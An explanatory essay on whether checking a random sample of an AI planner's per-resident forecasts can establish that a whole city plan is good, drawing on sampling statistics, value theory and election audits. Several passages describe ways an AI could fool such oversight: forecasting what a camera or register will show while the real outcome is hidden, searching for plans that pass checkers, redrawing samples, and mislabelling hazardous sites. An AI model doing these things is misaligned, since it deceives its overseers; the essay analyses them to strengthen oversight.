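# Judging a Whole Outcome by Checking a Sample of Forecasts About Its Parts

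## The question and a worked example

Some outcomes are too large for anyone to inspect in full. A ten-year plan for a city affects everyone who lives there, but the official who has to approve it can read only a summary, some averages and perhaps a few of its many thousands of pages. If the planner can predict what will happen in each small part of the outcome, someone else can pick a few parts at random, examine those predictions closely, and judge the plan from them. Auditors check invoices in much the same way, but they work with records that already exist. The people checking the plan have only predictions, and an AI system may have produced both those and the plan.

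If every forecast in a random sample of parts looks good, how confident can we be that the whole outcome is good? The question seems to have no single founding text. It draws on sampling statistics, research on forecasting, mechanism design (the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that give people reason to be honest), value theory (the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes an outcome good) and AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend).

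In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone call followed by emails, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell described to the programmer Jaan Tallinn an AI that would never act. He sketched it in two lines of code, one to compute a prediction from the available data and a hypothetical action, and one to print the prediction. The following year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky had the program also summarise its calculation for a human reader, including the action's probable intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. If the action is a plan for a city, that reader has far too much to read. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes one way to limit how much a person has to review. The system shows a person only a tiny, randomly chosen share of its intended actions, and for the rest it predicts what that person would have answered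 and does that. One person can then oversee many machines and spend hours on a single case.

### The city

An AI proposes a ten-year plan for a city of 1,000,000 residents. The plan covers housing, transport, water, clinics, policing and more, and nobody can follow all of it. The AI also forecasts each resident's life in the final year and gives a probability that the resident will be badly off. One forecast might describe a 61-year-old woman who still lives in her flat by the tram depot, works three days a week, and gets dialysis at a clinic that the plan would open in year four. The AI gives her a 3% probability of being badly off. Each resident's final year is one part of the outcome. The checkers can examine 300 of the forecasts.

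The sample is this small mostly because the cost of forecasts has fallen much faster than the cost of reading them carefully. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from mid-2026, the blog's writer asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch a question about the year 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8 and came with 212 sources. At that price a million forecasts cost $8 million, which a city with a ten-year plan could probably afford. If a careful check takes one hour, two people can check 300 forecasts in about a month, which leaves 999,700 unread. One person would need 500 working years to check the full million.

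"Badly off" also needs a definition before anyone draws a sample. Astral Codex Ten asked the forecasters whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Even this turned out to be ambiguous, because "rate" could mean the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. For the city, suppose that "badly off" means spending a month or more of the final year without a home, enough food, physical safety or necessary medical treatment. This definition is crude, but two checkers who read the same forecast will usually agree on whether the resident meets it.

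### The terms

A forecast is a description of something that has not happened yet, together with a probability. The woman's entry counts as one forecast, although it contains several claims (the flat, the job, the clinic), any of which could turn out wrong on its own.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If the AI gives 40,000 residents a 3% chance of being badly off, and it is well calibrated, about 1,200 of them will be. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If 2% of the city's million residents end up badly off, a forecaster who gave every resident a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would have told the city nothing about who needs help.

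The checker is the person or process that examines a sampled forecast and judges it. The checker can be a second AI, which saves human effort but is risky. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI systems produce, lists a version of this risk among its own limitations. In its implementation, the same AI writes the material for the checking tools and then the audit. The paper warns that an auditor with the same training as the builder may have the same blind spots, and suggests repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

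A part is bad if an ideal judge, careful and fully informed, would call it unacceptable. Real checkers have only an hour and a page of text, so they can pass a bad part or reject a fine one. Before the final year, even the ideal judge can assess only a resident's prospects under the plan, including the risks, so a 30% chance of losing one's home may well make a part bad even though the resident might keep it. A sample is clean if the checkers found no bad part in it, though it may still contain one they missed.

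An optimiser is a system that searches many plans and picks the one that scores highest by some measure. It doesn't have to carry out the plan it picks. Google Maps, which was Karnofsky's favourite example of a harmless AI, is a small optimiser by this definition because it scores several routes and displays the best. For the city, the important things are how many plans the AI searched and what measure it used to score them.

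### Checking a forecast and resolving it

Checking a forecast means judging it now, by asking whether the life it describes is acceptable and whether this plan could plausibly lead to that life. Resolving a forecast means finding out later whether it came true. People easily confuse the two, partly because "good forecast" can mean one that passes either test, but the results often differ. The dialysis patient's entry could pass both parts of the check, and the clinic might still never open. Or the AI could correctly predict that a certain resident will be sleeping in a stairwell. A checker who rejects that entry because such a year is unacceptable has found a fault in the plan, not in the AI's forecasting.

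The writer at Astral Codex Ten could not wait until 2040 to check the forecast about colds, so he compared several forecasters' answers. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate would halve, a rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at such questions) gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording. This is a reasonable check on plausibility, but it can't show whether the forecast is correct, because forecasters who rely on the same published research would probably agree even if the research was wrong.

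Plausibility checks are also awkward because the checker has to decide what to do when a forecast surprises him. The same writer asked both systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centres are doing. His own movement had committed money and effort to this cause, but the systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that this looked bad. He may have been right. Superforecasters have built their reputations on questions like who will win an election, and there is much less data on how well they forecast long-term changes to a whole society, a category that includes a ten-year city plan. But while a checker has to be willing to overrule some surprising forecasts, if he overrules all of them he is only comparing the AI with himself.

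Whether a predicted life is acceptable is the easier thing to judge when the harms are gross, but subtler harms can be missed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a person who looks at himself 24 hours ahead. He can tell that he has eaten and that nobody has shot him, but not necessarily that all is well, because somebody may have talked him into a position that he would never really endorse. The checkers in the city have a harder task than he does, because they are judging the lives of strangers ten years ahead. That is a good reason to define "badly off" in terms of homes, food, safety and medicine, because a page of description can settle whether someone has these. Under that definition, however, a plan could leave everyone fed and housed but quietly manipulated, and no forecast would show anyone as badly off.

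Waiting for forecasts to resolve has problems too, though it looks like the best of these checks. A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was right. If the woman with the 3% risk ends up badly off, the AI may still have been right about her. The city would know the forecasts were wrong only if something like 4,000 of the 40,000 residents at 3% ended up badly off, instead of 1,200. Somebody also has to measure the result. One reason FutureSearch's system gave for its low figure on colds was that the United States has no routine count of them across the population, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. The city would also get its answer only after the plan had ended. Karnofsky's general worry about large schemes was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and a forecast about year ten gives no feedback until year ten. Forecasts about the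 first year would resolve in time to change something, but they wouldn't directly test the forecasts about year ten.

### Four inferences

Even if the checkers read all 300 forecasts and find every one acceptable and plausible, they still need four inferences before they can say that the plan is good for the city.

Judging a city by its residents' forecasts requires an inference from the parts to the whole. The forecasts could show an acceptable year for each of a million residents even if the city's courts had stopped working or its mayor could no longer lose an election, because no single resident's forecast covers either. The inference would be safe if the city's value were separable, meaning that it was the sum of the values of its parts and each part's value didn't depend on what the other parts were like.

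Judging the whole outcome requires an inference from the sample to all the parts. This inference can fail if bad parts are rare, or if they cluster in a district with few names in the sample. The 300 sampled forecasts could then look fine while thousands of the unread ones would not. Scientists face a similar problem when they test predictions in places where they have measurements and then rely on them elsewhere. According to MIT's *Validation technique could help scientists make more accurate forecasts* (2025), popular ways of validating such predictions, such as those for weather or air pollution, can fail badly and leave people believing that a forecast is accurate when it isn't.

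People have to be able to learn the facts from the forecasts. They can't if the AI is mistaken, if it reports something other than what it predicts, or if it correctly predicts what people will see but leaves out what they won't. Christiano and colleagues built their central example around the last possibility. An AI runs a building that guards a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted pictures, and the AI carries out a sequence whose picture they like. The AI may accurately predict a picture of the diamond on its pedestal even though somebody will have swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. In the city example, the housing register might play the role of the camera. If the AI is in effect forecasting what the register will show, every forecast can come true while people sleep in stairwells, and checking the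 forecasts against the register would not reveal it.

Finally, they have to extend the inference from an ordinary plan to one that an optimiser selected. This fails when the search favoured plans whose forecasts would satisfy the checkers, because the top-scoring plans may include some whose harms the checkers cannot see. Tallinn made a related point in his 2011 reply to the idea of an AI that only prints predictions. He wrote that if this AI is connected to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, the two together are a powerful optimiser. The predictor itself has not changed. In the city example, someone could build such a loop without meaning any harm, by generating ten thousand plans, predicting how many of each plan's forecasts the checkers would pass, and keeping the plan with the highest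 number. A clean sample from that plan is much less surprising than one from a plan written without considering the checkers, whichever side is right about whether humans can judge an advanced AI's plans.

The optimiser can weaken the three existing links in the chain, rather than adding a fourth. Suppose a checker is 90% confident that the sample represents all the forecasts, 90% confident that the forecasts will then prove true, and 90% confident that good parts would then make a good city. That gives about 73% for the whole chain, but he may have formed all three figures by thinking about ordinary plans rather than optimised ones.

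## Dividing the outcome into parts

If the city's value is separable, it can be written as a plain sum. Number the parts from 1 to $N$, write $x_i$ for what happens in part $i$, and write $w_i(x_i)$ for how good or bad that is. The value of the whole is then

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x_i).$$

The average value of the 300 randomly sampled lives then estimates the average over all million, and multiplying it by a million gives an estimate of $W$. Bad luck in the draw or mistakes by the checkers can still make the estimate wrong, but dividing the city into lives leaves out none of its value.

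In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome tests for separability without assigning numbers to value. The test compares two ways the lives of a group of residents could go while everyone else's lives stay fixed. The better way must remain better whatever those other lives are. If every possible group passes, Broome calls the ranking of outcomes strongly separable. Given a few further conditions, such as the ranking having no sudden jumps, a sum can represent any strongly separable ranking.

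### Pairs

Suppose for a moment that the parts are pieces of the city's equipment. The plan takes a hospital's main generator out of service for repairs in March. A checker passes this, because the hospital has a backup. On another page, the plan takes the backup out of service in March too, and a checker passes that because the hospital has a main generator. Either outage alone costs very little, and both together leave the operating theatres dark. To represent this, the formula needs terms for pairs:

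$$W = \sum_{i} w_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

The term $w_{ij}$ is the value that parts $i$ and $j$ together add or subtract beyond their separate values. For the generators, it is zero unless both are off. A checker who judges one page at a time produces a value of $w_i$ for each page he reads but no value for any $w_{ij}$, even if he reads all million pages.

He could compare the 300 pages with one another, but that would cover only 44,850 pairs, and a million parts make about 500 billion. If every part had exactly one partner, as each generator does, a random 300 would include at least one complete pair of partners only about 4% of the time. Drawing random pairs instead of random parts is no better, since only one pair in a million would be partners. The checkers have to start from a list of suspected pairs, such as every main system with its backup, and drawing up that list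 takes knowledge of how the city works. A list of pairs would also miss dangerous combinations of three or more parts.

### What a sample can estimate

Some departures from a sum cause less trouble. On the total view, $W$ is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so we can estimate it by multiplying the sample mean by the number of residents. On the average view, the sample mean estimates $W$ directly, even though this view, unlike the total view, isn't separable. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, class it among the non-additive theories of value. For example, a newcomer with a wellbeing of 6 raises the average of a city at 5 and lowers the average of a city at 7. Her effect depends on everybody else's wellbeing, but the sample mean accounts for that.

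Prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as ranking outcomes by the sum of $g(w_i)$, where $w_i$ is a person's lifetime wellbeing and $g$ rises with wellbeing, but ever more slowly. If $g$ is the square root, for example, a gain from 1 to 4 counts as much as a gain from 4 to 9. A prioritarian checker would take the square root of each of his 300 scores before averaging them and change nothing else in the procedure.

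Rankings that depend on how people's levels compare can fail Broome's test. For example, a ranking of outcomes for four people might count the lowest wellbeing four times, the next lowest three times, the next twice and the highest once. This is a small version of what economists call a generalised Gini ranking. If all four are at 5, the score is 50. If they are at 10, 3, 5 and 5, it is 47, so the equal outcome is better. If the third and fourth people are instead at 80 and 30 in both outcomes, figures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain separability, the scores become 175 for (5, 5, 80, 30) and 182 for (10, 3, 80, 30). The ranking flips, although nothing has changed for the first two people, because the person at 10 goes from being the best off, with a weight of one, to the second worst off, with a weight of three.

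This does little harm to the sampling, because the score depends only on the list of wellbeing levels, not on who has them, and a random sample roughly matches the distribution of levels in that list. A sample of 300 lives can be used to estimate the gap between the comfortable and the poor, though not very well if the poorest are only a few hundred people. Leximin, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off, passes the separability test but is hard to judge from a sample. It is so sensitive to one person that no ordinary sum can represent it, and the resident who decides the ranking has a 0.03% chance of being in the sample. A failure of separability is therefore a poor guide to whether a sample will work. It is more useful to ask whether the value depends on the overall distribution of levels, on a few extreme cases, or on which particular parts occur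 together.

Another reason not to worry too much about equality is that, as Tarsney and Thomas show, a wide range of non-additive theories come to agree with additive ones about a choice if it leaves enough people unaffected. Various egalitarian theories converge on prioritarianism, for example. A plan for a city of a million people leaves about eight billion others more or less as they were, so someone who cares about equality across the world may be able to add up the residents' values. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who cares about equality within the city.

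### Organic unities and a million good lives

These theories all take value to depend on how well each person fares. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore made the more general claim that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody sees is worth little or nothing, and that bare consciousness may not be worth much either, but that consciousness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. Moore called such wholes organic. He also insisted that the parts gain no value by belonging to one. He compared the opposite view to concluding that because there are two stones, each stone is two. If he is right, a checker could judge every part correctly, with as much context as he liked, and still miss the extra value, because none of the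 parts contains it.

Philosophers who dislike this conclusion have other ways to handle the examples. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) discusses a person who takes pleasure in someone else's suffering. Moore held that the pleasure is good even here, so the badness has to belong to the combination of the pleasure and the suffering. Kant held that happiness is good only when a person of good will has it, so this pleasure would not be good. Another reply is that the bare state of being pleased has no value, because it leaves out what the person is pleased about. On either reply, the remedy is to put more detail on the page, because a page that describes a resident as contented will pass, but probably won't if it adds that he is contented because the family next door has lost its home.

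Heathwood also describes a dispute about variety. Some philosophers think a life of varied days is better than one that repeats a single day, even if each day is equally good. Their critics answer that repetition is bad only because of its effects, such as boredom. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human values, imagines a mind that has almost all of our values but no dislike of repetition. The mind spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". His main concern is what happens when an optimiser lacks one of our values, but a variant of the example is also a good test of single-life checks.

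Suppose the plan gives all million residents the same excellent year, with identical flats, jobs and friendships. Every page would pass, even if the checkers read all million. Unlike in the case of the generators, the sample does contain evidence of this sameness, because 300 identical pages leave very little doubt about the rest. The checkers would miss it only if they judged each page separately and never compared them.

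It is debatable whether the single-life checks have missed anything bad. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay didn't share his intuition about the replayed experience. On the total view, this city is as good as a varied one where people fare equally well. And if repetition is bad only because it bores people, there is nothing wrong with a city where nobody is bored. The official can see, without resolving this debate, that relying on the single-life checks decides it in favour of the identical city.

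One can try to save these checks by counting such values as part of individual lives. In *The value of living longer*, Broome calls this dispersing a value. He thinks it works for equality, because inequality is unfair to particular people and so is bad for them. A resident's page could then include whether she gets less help than others with the same needs. But he warns against dispersing values arbitrarily. If biodiversity isn't part of people's wellbeing, we could still credit each person with a share of its value, but we could only calculate the shares from the total, which is what we were trying to find. Some of the value of the city's working courts seems to belong on residents' pages, since a tenant who cannot enforce her lease is plausibly worse off, but it would be a stretch to say that all of it does.

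### The same forecasts for two different cities

The examples so far treat each $x_i$ as a definite result. Real forecasts are mostly probabilities, which allow another kind of gap. Imagine two cities, Alder and Birch, each with a million residents. Every resident has a 1% chance of ruin in the final year. In Alder the risks are independent. One person might have a fire, another might fall ill, and a third might lose his savings. In Birch everybody lives below the same dam, which has a 1% chance of failing.

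The expected number of ruined residents is 10,000 in both cities. In Alder the actual number will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300, while in Birch it will be either zero or a million. Each resident's page gives the same 1% in either city, so an official who read every page could not tell which city he was looking at. The cities differ only in the joint distribution, which the pages do not include.

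An official who adds up value and is neutral about risk has no reason to care about the difference between Alder and Birch, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the single forecasts are enough to work those out. The difference matters if $W$ has interaction terms, and it surely does here, since ten thousand ruined people in Alder have 990,000 neighbours who can take them in, while nobody in Birch could do so if the dam failed. It also matters if risk to the total is bad in itself. Broome argues that many economists have assumed neutrality about risks to a person's wellbeing partly because they confused two meanings of the word "utility". A certain hour of something good may well be better for someone than an even chance of two hours or none, and an official may reasonably think the same about a city.

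The easiest way to tell the cities apart is to ask for a forecast of the total number of residents ruined. If the official asks how likely it is that more than 20,000 residents will be ruined, an honest and competent forecaster will answer practically zero for Alder and 1% for Birch.

He could also ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, he could ask how likely a resident is to be ruined if her neighbour is. The answer is 1% in Alder and 100% in Birch. This works less well for local risks if he picks the residents at random. Suppose a city has 1,000 districts of 1,000 people, and each district has a dam with a 1% chance of failing. Two randomly chosen residents almost always live in different districts, so the conditional forecast for them is 1%, as in Alder. The official would have to ask about people who share a street, an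 employer or a water main. A question about the total number ruined would still distinguish this city from Alder, because the standard deviation of that number is about 3,100 in this city and only about 100 in Alder.

Or the AI could generate complete futures at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, and the checkers could read several residents' pages from the same future. How they spend their 300 checks then makes a big difference:

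- One page from each of 300 futures shows about three ruined residents on average in either city, so it cannot separate them.
- Two pages from each of 150 futures work much better. In Birch there is a 78% chance of finding at least one future in which both residents are ruined, and in Alder the chance is about 1.5%.
- With all 300 pages from one future, the checkers of Birch would see no ruin at all 99 times in 100.

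### Who is on the list

A sample can represent only the parts in the sampling frame. For the city, the obvious frame is a list of the people who will live there in the final year. Suppose higher rents drive out 50,000 poor residents in year three, and 50,000 richer people move into their homes. The list still has a million names, every forecast on it may be accurate, and the average has probably gone up. But the list leaves out the displaced residents and anyone who died because the plan closed a hospital. A larger sample would not fix this, because these people would be missing even if someone read every forecast on the list.

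A better frame lists everyone who lives in the city on the day the official approves the plan and everyone who arrives or is born later, and keeps them on the list wherever they go. In this example, ignoring births and other moves, it would have 1,050,000 names, and a sample of 300 would include about 14 of the people the rents drove out. Using a register of addresses as the source of names would leave out people who sleep in stairwells, who are badly off, and might count a person with two flats twice. Any list of the city's residents leaves out people in the town downstream.

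Final-year lists also have a subtler fault, which is that a single year doesn't show how years combine into lives. Broome's *Population, separability, and discounting* illustrates this with small grids of people and years. In one world people live for two years and in another they live for four, but both always have exactly two people alive, with the same wellbeing. Each year looks identical in the two worlds, so a method that values years separately has to rank the worlds equally, although most people would think the longer lives better. A second pair of grids concerns equality. In one world some people spend their whole lives at level 1 and others at level 2, while in the other everyone starts at level 1 and ends at level 2. In both worlds, every year contains one person at each level. Similarly, if a final-year sample shows that half the city is poor, the poor might be a permanent underclass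 or they might just be the young. If the pages gave ages and histories, a checker could often tell which, but he would no longer be judging the final year alone.

Including the dead raises the problem of how to judge them. In a city this size, tens of thousands of people would die over ten years under any plan, mostly from old age, so a death can't automatically make a part bad. One proposal, which Broome attributes to Iwao Hirose, is to record each death as a loss at the time it happens, equal to the good years the person would otherwise have had. Broome objects that this counts the loss twice, because a year that somebody doesn't live already adds nothing to the total. In his example, people live two good years and then either die or live two more years so miserable that they would have been better off dead. With the deduction for each death, the world with the miserable years scores higher,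 at one and a half units of wellbeing a year against zero. For the city, it seems safer to have each page cover the person's whole life under the plan, so that a checker can tell an early death, such as one at 44, from a death in old age.

### Choosing the parts

The city could make a forecast for each district, year, or institution instead of each resident, or for each step in the chain of causes by which the plan is supposed to work.

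| Part | What a check can show | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| A person's life | Hunger, untreated illness, homelessness | Courts, elections, risks that many people share |
| A place | Floods, pollution, a failing school | One household's misery in a pleasant street, people who have left |
| A period | Shortages and breakdowns across the city | Early deaths, lifelong poverty, debts that fall due later |
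| An institution | A clinic with no staff, a court with no judges | People whom no institution serves, two institutions that each rely on the other |
| A causal step | A bridge that needs more steel than the city can buy | Steps that fail together, side effects outside the chain |

With larger parts, a single check can cover more of the interactions. If the part is a district of 1,000 people, a checker can in principle notice a feud among the residents or that they all work at the same factory. But a checker who spends an hour on the district has only 3.6 seconds for each resident. The city could also draw some of its 300 checks from each row of the table. Adding up value across the rows would count many harms more than once, but checkers who are only looking for bad parts don't need to add anything up.

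Causal steps are probably the most tempting choice for engineers, who can test and repair each one separately. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) provides some recent evidence on what such tests miss. It studied a program, containing no language model, that picks investment portfolios in a simulated market. One component generates scenarios of possible returns, and a later one uses these scenarios and estimates calculated from them to choose the portfolio. Alzahrani replaced different pieces of this information with accurate versions and measured the change in the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility), which started at 0.635. Correcting only the estimated average returns added 0.020 (95% interval ±0.206), correcting only the scenarios added 0.079 (±0.066), and correcting both added 0.221 (±0.160).

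The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the pieces interact. But the experiment had only six simulation runs, and the interval for the interaction includes zero. Alzahrani therefore claims that the joint repair helped, but leaves open whether it helped more than the sum of the two separate repairs. The result is also about repairing a program, which is a very different task from judging a city.

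Another test from the same paper may be more useful to the checkers. Alzahrani gave the component that simulates returns perfect information about whether the market was booming, stagnant or in crisis, and saw no clear improvement. But the component's output reflected only 29% of the true difference in average returns between booms and crises, which could have hidden the benefit of the information, so Alzahrani recorded as unresolved whether the information helps. Similarly, better flood warnings in the city might look useless when that step is tested alone if the plan has no buses to take people away.

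## Drawing the sample and stating what it proves

Suppose the city has settled on residents as its parts and has a complete list of them. To keep the numbers round, ignore arrivals and departures, so that the list has $N$ = 1,000,000 names. Some unknown number $D$ of these residents are bad parts. The checkers draw $n$ names at random, in such a way that every possible set of $n$ names is equally likely, and for now assume that they recognise every bad part they read. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, of which $\binom{N-D}{n}$ contain no bad part, so the chance of a clean sample is

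$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = \prod_{j=0}^{D-1}\frac{N-n-j}{N-j}.$$

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. The product on the right comes from placing the bad parts one at a time among the names that the checkers did not draw. The first bad part has $N-n$ safe places out of $N$, the second has $N-n-1$ out of $N-1$, and so on. When $D$ is small compared with the number of unread names, every factor is close to $1-n/N$, and the formula simplifies to

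$$P(\text{clean}) \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{D} \approx e^{-nD/N}.$$

With 300 checks and 10,000 bad parts, the exact chance of a clean sample is 4.9%, and the simpler formula gives 5.0%.

Setting the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solving for $D$ gives $nD/N = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so $D/N \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three, which says with 95% confidence that after $n$ clean checks, the share of bad parts is at most $3/n$. After 300 clean checks in the city, 1% of residents, or 10,000 people, could still be badly off.

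This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. The 95% describes the procedure, not the city. If more than 1% of residents were badly off, there would be a less than 5% chance that a random sample of 300 included none of them. How sure the official should be afterwards depends partly on what he believed before. If he first thought every share of badly off residents from 0 to 100% was equally likely, he should now be about 95% sure that the share is below 1%, which matches the procedure's 95%. If he had reason to expect trouble, he should be less sure.

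The size of the city hardly affects the error rate that a sample can rule out. If 300 checks find no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, whether the population is 100,000 or a hundred million. But 1% is 1,000 people in the first case and a million in the second, so an official who cares about the number of people learns less from the same sample as the population grows.

The chance of missing the bad parts is also the same whether they are scattered across the city or all on one estate, because all the randomness comes from the draw. But this holds only if the checkers draw individual names from the whole city. Suppose they save time by picking one district of 1,000 people at random and reading 300 pages from it. If the 10,000 bad parts fill ten of the city's 1,000 districts, the checkers will see nothing wrong 99% of the time.

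They also have to accept the first draw. If exactly 1% of residents are badly off, each new sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them, so a planner who may keep drawing new samples has a better than even chance of getting such a sample within 14 attempts.

### Checkers who miss things

Real checkers overlook some of the bad parts they read. If a checker catches each one with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance that he reports nothing becomes

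$$P(\text{nothing reported}) \approx \left(1-\frac{sn}{N}\right)^{D},$$

and the rule of three becomes $3/(sn)$. A checker who misses half of the bad parts therefore doubles the bound, from 10,000 residents to 20,000. The table shows what various numbers of clean checks establish about the city at 95% confidence, at one hour per check and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Clean checks | Working years | Most bad parts, if the checker misses none | Most bad parts, if he misses half |
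|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.15 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 29,200 | 15 | 100 | 200 |
| 950,000 | 475 | 0 | 4 |

Showing that at most 100 residents are badly off takes nearly 30,000 checks. If only one resident is badly off, the chance of drawing her is $n/N$, so finding her with 95% probability takes 950,000 checks, which saves the city only a twentieth of the work. A checker who misses half of the badly off residents he reads about can never establish that there are none. If he read all million pages and reported nothing, there could still be four, because he would miss all four about 6% of the time.

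For this purpose, it is usually better to have a second reader read new pages than reread the first reader's. Two independent readers who each miss half of what they are looking for will together catch three quarters of it. If both read the same 150 pages, their work is equivalent to about 112 perfect checks, whereas 300 pages read once are equivalent to 150.

The city could estimate $s$ by mixing in deliberately spoiled pages, for example by deleting the dialysis clinic from a patient's year. If the checkers catch 40 of 50 such pages, $s$ is about 0.8 and the bound is about 12,500 residents. This estimate covers only the kinds of faults that the spoiler thought of. For the quiet manipulation that no page records, $s$ is zero, so no number of clean checks can bound it.

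False alarms are a different problem, because a checker who wrongly rejects 1% of good pages will find all 300 acceptable only 5% of the time, even in a flawless city. The obvious solution is to recheck every page he rejects, but the recheck must be able to confirm the rejection. If the planner can explain away each rejected page and nobody rechecks the accepted ones, the remaining errors will all be bad pages counted as good.

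### Where to spend the checks

In stratified sampling, the checkers divide the list into groups and draw a set number from each. If they draw the same fraction from every group, each resident still has the same chance of being drawn, and the bound on the total number of bad parts doesn't change, because $(1-n/N)^D$ doesn't depend on how the $D$ bad parts are spread across groups. Stratifying this way does help estimate averages. If wellbeing differs a lot between rich and poor districts, fixing the number of pages drawn from each prevents the sample from including too many from one of them by chance.

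Stratifying helps find bad parts mainly when the checkers have reason to treat the groups differently. Suppose 2,000 residents depend on regular hospital treatment. A simple random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them. If the official gives them 100 of the 300 checks and all 300 come out clean, he can say that at most about 60 of them are badly off. The other 998,000 residents then get only 200 checks, which raises the limit for them from about 10,000 to about 15,000. He can claim both limits at once with 95% confidence, because if either were false, the chance of 300 clean checks would be below 5%. Dividing the checks this way looks worthwhile if the plan is most likely to go wrong for hospital patients, but not if the official has only guessed that it is.

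The checkers could also draw parts in proportion to the harm each could do. Financial auditors do something similar when they make a £10,000 invoice ten times as likely to be drawn as a £1,000 one. A clean sample then limits the share of all possible harm that sits in bad parts, again to $3/n$. This changes little when the parts are residents, because one person's ruin counts about as much as another's, but it changes a great deal when the parts are institutions. If the city had 10,000 institutions and its waterworks accounted for 5% of all possible harm, an equal-chance sample of 300 would include the waterworks 3% of the time. A sample of 300 draws in proportion to possible harm would miss it in only about one of every five million samples.

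The method depends on knowing the possible harms before looking, and that information must not come from the AI that made the plan. If the AI lists a chemical store as a garden shed, the checkers will almost never draw it. Someone else should set each site's weight in the draw, based on the worst that kind of site could do.

### Elections

Election officials regularly verify a whole outcome from a small random sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and examine them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit. The political scientist Mark Lindeman and the statistician Philip Stark set out the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction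 to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012).

In the simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, the auditors don't compare the ballots with anything. Take a contest between two candidates in which the reported winner has a share $s$ of the votes. The auditors start with a number $T=1$. Each time they draw a vote for the reported winner, they multiply $T$ by $2s$, and each time they draw a vote for the loser, they multiply it by $2(1-s)$. After $w$ votes for the winner and $l$ for the loser,

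$$T = (2s)^{w}\,\bigl(2(1-s)\bigr)^{l}.$$

They stop and confirm the result once $T$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the risk limit. (This leaves out a small tolerance that Lindeman and Stark subtract from $s$.) With a reported share of 55% and a risk limit of 5%, each vote for the winner multiplies $T$ by 1.1, each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the audit ends when $T$ reaches 20.

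If the reported winner actually tied or lost, at most half of the votes are his, and the average multiplier is at most $\tfrac12(2s)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-s)=1$. $T$ then starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That remains true however often the auditors look at $T$, so they can draw one ballot at a time and stop as soon as it reaches 20. The planner who kept asking for new samples had no such limit on the chance of a lucky result.

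If the reported shares are right, the average number of ballots is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the margin as a share of the votes. At a 5% risk limit, a margin of 10% takes about 600 ballots and a margin of 1% takes about 60,000. The number of voters makes little difference unless it is small, in which case a full count may be cheaper.

When the machine keeps a record of how it read each ballot, auditors can compare that record with the paper and need far fewer ballots. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the reported margin is a fraction $m$ of the ballots, a false result requires errors on at least $m/2$ of them. By the rule of three, ruling that out takes about $3/(m/2)=6/m$ error-free comparisons, or about 60 for a margin of 10% and 600 for 1%.

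Much of this efficiency comes from the way votes add up. A misread ballot does the same damage to the count regardless of the others, so a limit on the number of errors also limits their combined effect. An election can also tolerate a few errors. If at most 1% of ballots are wrong and the margin is 10%, the errors can't change the winner. The city could state a margin of its own. If the official's standard is that fewer than 2% of residents should be badly off, 300 clean checks are strong evidence that the city meets it, since a city at 2% would produce such a sample only about once in 430 tries. But if his standard is that no hospital may lose power during surgery, the plan has no room for error, and a limit of 1% is nearly useless.

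The audit also depends on paper records that are independent of the machine. A voter marks a ballot, or at least has a chance to read it, before the machine counts it, so a software fault at the count cannot change what is on the paper. If ballots are missing or someone has tampered with the boxes, even a perfect sample of what remains proves little. The city will have no such independent record until the final year has passed, so a checker who draws a resident's name before then will find only the forecast he is supposed to check.

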